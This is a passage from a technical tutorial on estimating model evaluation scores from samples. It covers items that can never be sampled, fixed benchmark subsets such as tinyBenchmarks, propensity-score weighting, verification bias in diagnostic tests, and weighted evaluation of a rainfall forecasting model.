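The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard betting, but a version without the surrogate or uneven sampling already needed 37% to 46% fewer. Avoiding repeats cannot explain much of that reduction, because these runs scored at most 12% of each pool. Differences in how the two methods scale the values and set the bets probably account for most of it. Adding the surrogate and uneven sampling together reduced the number of labels by a further 18% to 37%. The label counts don't include the compute needed to run the target model on the whole pool, which the sampling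 rule requires.

In a separate simulation, the CELEUS interval missed the true value at the stopping point in 2.1% of runs. The interval from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the items as results arrive, missed it in 16.1% of runs. Both methods had a target miss rate of 5%. The point estimate reported with a CELEUS interval is unbiased if the sample size is fixed in advance, but not if the stopping point depends on the results.

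CELEUS estimates the population score, so it widens each interval to allow for the pool's own error. With the settings in the experiments, this adds about half a point on each side for the large pools. For a pool of 1,000 items it would add 4.7 points on each side, and the interval could never be as narrow as 5 points. An evaluator who only wants L can leave this step out.

Being able to stop early takes extra labels at this precision. With uniform sampling and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an interval 5 points wide with 2,952 labels, fewer than the full CELEUS method needed on any of the three tasks. The normal interval needs at most 1,537. An evaluator who knows the required width beforehand and can wait until the end to look at the results should fix the sample size. A confidence sequence is worth the extra labels when the answer may become clear early,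 for example when a model is so far below a required accuracy that a wide interval is enough to reject it.

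## Unknown or zero sampling probabilities

All the estimators so far assume that every item has a known, positive probability of being sampled. Some designs never sample part of the pool, and sometimes nobody recorded the probabilities.

### Items that the design can never select

Suppose 60 of the 200 hard items in the running example are legal questions, and the evaluator has no lawyer to grade them. Their inclusion probability is zero, so the sum in the unbiasedness proof covers only the other 940 items:

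E[L̂] = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i over items with π_i > 0 = L − (1/N) Σ ℓ_i over items with π_i = 0.

The bias is therefore minus the total loss of the unreachable items, divided by N. If the model gets 30 of the 60 legal questions wrong, the estimate centres on 11% instead of 14%, however many other items the evaluator scores. The Hájek estimator centres on 110/940, or 11.7%, which amounts to assuming that the model's error rate is the same on the legal questions as on the rest.

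The evaluator can bound the score without any assumption about the legal questions. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so M unreachable items add between 0 and M/N to the score. Here the true score must lie between 11% and 17%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With the usual probabilities for the other items, the standard error is 2.8 points, and a typical 95% interval for the reachable part runs from 5.4% to 16.6%. Adding 6 points at the upper end gives an interval for L from 5.4% to 22.6%. More labels would narrow this interval, but its width would never fall below 6 points.

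Paying a lawyer to grade about ten of the 60 legal questions, drawn at random, removes the bias. The standard error is then 3.1 points, and a typical interval runs from 7.9% to 20.1%. An evaluator who can't do that should drop the legal questions from the pool and report the score as covering only the other 940 items.

Predictions can also replace the missing losses. The bias of the difference estimator is the total predicted loss on the unreachable items minus their total actual loss, divided by N. Predicting a loss of 0.5 for each legal question gives no bias here, since the model fails half of them. Predicting 0.05 makes the estimate 2.7 points too low on average, and no sample from the other items would reveal the mistake.

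### Subsets picked by a fixed rule

A rule that always picks the same 100 of the 1,000 items gives those items π = 1 and all the others π = 0. If the model fails 14 of the 100, the bounds on its failure rate over all 1,000 items are 1.4% and 91.4%, which are too far apart to be useful. Anyone who reports a full-test-set score from such a subset relies on a separate model to predict the other 900 results.

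A well-known example comes from Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, who picked 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU. They started from the results of earlier language models on every question, and their simplest method had three steps:

1. Describe each question by the list of earlier models that got it right.
2. Sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar lists, and keep the question closest to the centre of each cluster.
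3. Run the new model on the 100 representatives, and weight each result by its cluster's share of the pool.

The rule always picks the central question in each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size, so one from a cluster of 140 counts for 140. The estimate is therefore right only if the new model does as well on the central questions as on their neighbours. Drawing one question at random from each cluster would make the same formula unbiased, because the weights would then be Horvitz-Thompson weights.

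Polo and colleagues' best method also uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It gives each model a few ability numbers and each question a difficulty and a set of required abilities, which together determine the chance of a correct answer. They clustered the questions by difficulty and required abilities, estimated the new model's abilities from its 100 answers, and predicted its results on the rest. They then combined this prediction with the weighted average of its scores on the representative questions. The average error on MMLU was about 2 points, compared with about 4 points for a simple random sample of 100 questions when a model has 50% accuracy.

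The method stayed accurate on models newer than those it was trained on. On 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, the item-response version lost little accuracy, while the simpler clusters did clearly worse. Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and advised updating the subset regularly.

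However, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that the item-response model behind the tiny benchmarks fits its data poorly. A standard misfit index, on which values above 0.10 count as poor, was between 364 and 647 on five benchmarks. They attribute the poor fit to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. Values that large probably mean that the fitting failed, though a badly fitted model can still predict an average reasonably well.

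Li, Tang and colleagues instead choose questions one at a time, at random from the five that would reveal most about the model's ability. In the simplest item-response model, the most informative question is one that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A strong model and a weak one would therefore both get about half of their questions right, so the plain average is almost useless for estimating the full-test-set score. Step-by-step weights cannot correct the average either, because all but five questions have probability zero at each step. The method also discards questions that earlier models got right more than 95% of the time, so a new model's failures on those questions don't lower its score.

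### How well the predictions do

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had the results of at least 84 models on every question. They treated some models' results as known and estimated the scores of the others from at most 50 questions each.

Prediction worked well when the models were split at random. The blended method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the average error by 30% compared with the plain average of 50 random questions. A much simpler method reduced it by 37%. It draws 50 questions at random, then fits a regression on the known models to predict the full score from those 50 results. Repeating this 10,000 times and keeping the best set of questions increased the reduction only to 42%. The choice of questions therefore matters little, and most of the benefit comes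 from learning how the sampled results relate to the full score.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the known models were the weaker ones and the new models the strongest. Most methods then failed to beat the plain average, including the regression, even though it starts from a random sample. The regression formula does not use the sampling probabilities, so nothing corrects the estimate when the relation between the sample and the full score changes. Only a version of the difference estimator beat the plain average in both settings, usually by a modest margin. The second setting is more relevant because evaluators most often need an estimate for a model better than its predecessors.

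A bad prediction rule also improves only a little with more data. *Random Is Almost Enough?* reports experiments on 44 text benchmarks. Averaged over sample sizes from 2% to 50% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points for random sampling, 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.5 for Anchor Points, an earlier method based on cluster representatives. With half the questions scored, the error was 1.1 points for random sampling and 4.7 for Anchor Points.

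The paper's own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their averages over a larger random pool. BestRand's average error was 2.9 points. Discarding subsets makes the plain average slightly biased, but the bias was evidently small compared with the gain in precision.

Fixed subsets look best when the system being tested changes slowly. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They used 287 runs from the first 28 days to choose questions and fit models, then estimated the pass rates of 287 runs from the next 24 days. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

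| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset, one question per difficulty level | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Fixed subset, clusters by past results | 2.46 | 2.12 |
| Fixed subset, clusters by item-response numbers | 2.88 | 2.07 |
| Most informative question next, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

All the methods except random sampling use item-response predictions for the questions they skip. Cluster representatives were worse than random sampling at 200 or more questions. At 400 of the 519 questions, they were off by about 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for random sampling. The subset spread evenly over difficulty levels did better, and the adaptive method did best.

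She and Lin still deployed the difficulty-based subset, because the system runs questions in parallel and an adaptive method has to wait for each answer. A fixed subset also lets developers compare versions of the agent question by question. On 299 runs of five other families of agents, the subset had an error of 1.47 points at 200 questions, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

They also tried reusing old verdicts for questions that had nearly always passed or nearly always failed during the previous week. When the agent ran about 39% of the questions, the error was 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 for a random sample of that size. Rounding probably causes much of this error, since a question that passes 85% of the time is treated as if it always passes.

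The difficulty-based subset beats random sampling by 0.3 to 0.4 points at these sizes, but only while the ordering by difficulty stays valid. She and Lin used one benchmark, and they suggest that the agent was mature and changed little during the study. They recommend refitting after any major change to the agent and periodically running all the questions to measure the error. For a single evaluation of an unfamiliar model, a random sample is safer, and the predictions can still be used in the difference estimator.

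### Probabilities that nobody recorded

When every item had some chance of selection but the probabilities are unknown, evaluators usually estimate them. They collect features of every item, such as its topic, length or difficulty, and fit a model that uses these features to predict the probability that the item is in the sample. This predicted probability, called a *propensity score*, replaces π_i in the Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek formula.

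Estimating the probabilities works very well if the evaluator in the running example lost the sampling design but can still tell hard items from easy ones. If the sample contains 45 of the 200 hard items and 55 of the 800 easy ones, the estimated probabilities are 0.225 and 0.069. The weights always add up to exactly 1,000, as in a stratified design. The standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for the true probabilities under Poisson sampling.

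The features of the scored items alone are not enough to estimate the selection probabilities, because they contain no information about which items were not selected. When the features of the whole population are also unavailable, Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, use a second sample with known probabilities that records only the features. Weighted by Horvitz-Thompson, this sample stands in for the population when they fit the propensity model. They also warn against pooling the two samples and predicting which one a unit came from, because that is a different probability and gives biased estimates.

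The method rests on two main assumptions. Every item must have had some chance of selection, and the selection must not depend on the loss once the features are known. The second assumption, often called *ignorability*, fails easily in a deployed system. Suppose that users complain, so that within each difficulty group an error is twice as likely as a correct answer to reach a grader. On average the graders still see 50 hard items and 50 easy ones, and the estimated probabilities are still 0.25 and 0.0625. But two thirds of the graded hard items are now errors, as are 9.5% of the graded easy ones, and the weighted estimate centres on

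0.2 × 66.7% + 0.8 × 9.5% = 21%,

when the truth is 14%. The list of scored items looks the same as before, so no check of the propensity model could find the problem.

The evaluator can still work out how much this might matter. If a share q of the items graded in a group were errors, and errors were k times as likely as non-errors to reach the graders, the group's true error rate is q/(q + k(1 − q)). For k = 2, this recovers the error rates of 50% and 5% and gives a score of 14%. If errors were instead half as likely to reach the graders, the score would be 30%. If the evaluator will assume only that k lies between a half and 2, the score could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

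A better solution is to draw a new random sample, with known probabilities, from the ungraded items. The 100 items already graded each get a weight of 1. If the evaluator scores 100 of the other 900 items this way, the estimate of the full-test-set score is unbiased no matter how the first 100 were chosen, and its standard error is 2.7 points.

### A wrong model of the selection

Even if ignorability holds, the propensity model can have the wrong form. Kang and Schafer built a simulation in which the true average was 210 and about half the units had an observed value. The observed units averaged 200, so ignoring the missing ones gave an error of about 10. Four features fully explained which values were missing, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. A logistic regression on the distorted features looked sound on the usual checks, and its predictions on the log-odds scale correlated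 at about 0.9 with those of the correct model. The table shows root-mean-square errors over 1,000 simulated samples.

| Method | 200 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the correct propensity model | 3.86 | 1.81 |
| Weights from the distorted features | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Five groups by estimated propensity, distorted features | 4.28 | 3.19 |
| Predicting the missing values, distorted features | 3.26 | 1.72 |
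| Predictions plus weighted correction, both distorted | 12.96 | 157.21 |

With the distorted features, weighting got worse as the sample grew, and at 1,000 units it was worse than making no correction. The model gave some observed units probabilities close to zero, and therefore enormous weights, and larger samples are more likely to contain such units. The weighted correction, which is the difference estimator with estimated probabilities, multiplied the prediction errors by the same weights and did far worse than weighting alone.

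Predicting the missing values directly worked best here because the features predicted the outcome closely. Right-or-wrong marks are usually much harder to predict, so grouping items by estimated propensity is a sensible compromise for them. Grouping replaces the extreme weights with group averages, and its error did not grow with the sample size in this simulation.

### Verifying only some of the results

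Doctors face the problem of unrecorded selection when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Many patients with a negative result never have the biopsy that would show whether the result was right. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem in 1983 and proposed a correction that amounts to weighting each verified patient by the inverse of the verification rate among patients with the same test result.

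Suppose 1,000 patients take a test. Of the 200 who test positive, 120 have the disease, and of the 800 who test negative, 40 do. The test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is 120/160, or 75%. If doctors biopsy 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, they find 108 and 4 cases, so the unweighted estimate is 108/112, or 96%. Dividing each count by its biopsy rate recovers the 120 and 40 cases and the sensitivity of 75%.

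This works only if doctors decide whether to order a biopsy from the test result alone, but they also respond to symptoms. Suppose they still verify 80 of the 800 negatives, but those 80 include 12 of the 40 patients who have the disease. The weighted count of missed cases is 12 × 10 = 120, and the estimated sensitivity is 50%. The plain estimate, 108/120 or 90%, is closer to the truth than the corrected one. If the records include the symptoms, the analyst can compute verification rates within groups of patients with similar symptoms and test results. The same problem arises for a filter that flags harmful messages if reviewers look at unflagged messages mainly when someone has reported them.

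### A test set with recorded probabilities

Recorded probabilities make the ignorability assumption unnecessary, even when the selection depends directly on the outcome. The rainfall study by Metzl and colleagues is a good example because they favoured cases in which rain actually fell. Each candidate was a sequence of three radar images covering 128 by 128 kilometres, and its acceptance probability was

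0.004 + 2 × (average over all pixels of 1 − e^(−rain rate)),

capped at 1, with the rain rate in millimetres per hour. A completely dry sequence therefore had a probability of 0.004 and a weight of 250. The program compared a random number, from a generator with a fixed seed, with this probability and stored the probability alongside every sequence it accepted.

The forecasting model takes only satellite images as input, but a propensity model based on those images would not have been enough, because sequences with identical images were more likely to enter the test set if heavier rain followed.

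Weighting the rainy test set gave the same frequency bias for light rain as the uniform set. The table adds other scores. The *critical success index* is the number of correctly forecast rain pixels divided by the number of pixels where rain was forecast or fell. The forecast error evaluates the 20 forecasts that the model makes for each case as a set, and lower is better.

| Score | Uniform set | Rainy set, plain | Rainy set, weighted |
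|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, moderate rain or more | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Frequency bias, strong rain | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Critical success index, light rain or more | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.198 |
| Forecast error | 0.627 | 3.911 | 0.635 |

The model forecasts too little moderate and strong rain, but the plain scores from the rainy set greatly exaggerate the shortfall. The 95% interval for the weighted frequency bias of light rain, 1.42 to 1.70, was about as narrow as the interval from the uniform set, despite the weights of 250. One likely reason is that both test sets cover the same 27 weeks, and differences between weeks account for much of the uncertainty.

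The plain scores would also have led developers to the wrong settings. Metzl and colleagues varied a parameter that controls how strongly the satellite images steer the forecast. On the rainy set, nearly every plain score was best at the highest value, 4, or about as good there as at 2. On the uniform set, raising the parameter from 1 to 4 increased the frequency bias for strong rain from 0.69 to 6.47, so the model forecast strong rain over an area more than six times as large as the area where it fell. The weighted scores matched those of the uniform set, so developers using them would have seen the problem.

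Weighting is impossible for SEVIR, a popular collection of storm images, because its curators picked particular events and gave all other moments no chance of inclusion. Metzl and colleagues found that only one of the earlier studies they surveyed had used such weights.

### What to record when drawing the sample

Recording a sample takes little effort at the time, and nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards. The record should contain:

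- The design, including the list of items in the pool, the selection rule and any groups or clusters. If the sampling had several stages, the record needs the probability at each one, because they multiply. When Wadekar and Reiter tested classifiers on a random fifth of a survey sample, for example, they had to multiply every survey weight by five.
- The inclusion probability of every item in the pool, including the unsampled ones, since the largest weight may belong to an item that the sample missed. If the evaluator chose items one at a time, the record needs the order of the draws and the probability of each draw at the time.
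- The random seed and the version of the sampling program, so that someone else can draw the same sample again. If the evaluator rejected a sample and drew another, the record should include the reason and the rule for rejecting it.
- Every sampled item that the evaluator dropped or the model left unanswered, with the reason. If five of the sampled hard items in the running example time out, each has a weight of 4, so counting them all as right or all as wrong changes the estimate by 2 points. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by deciding before the run that a timeout counts as an error.
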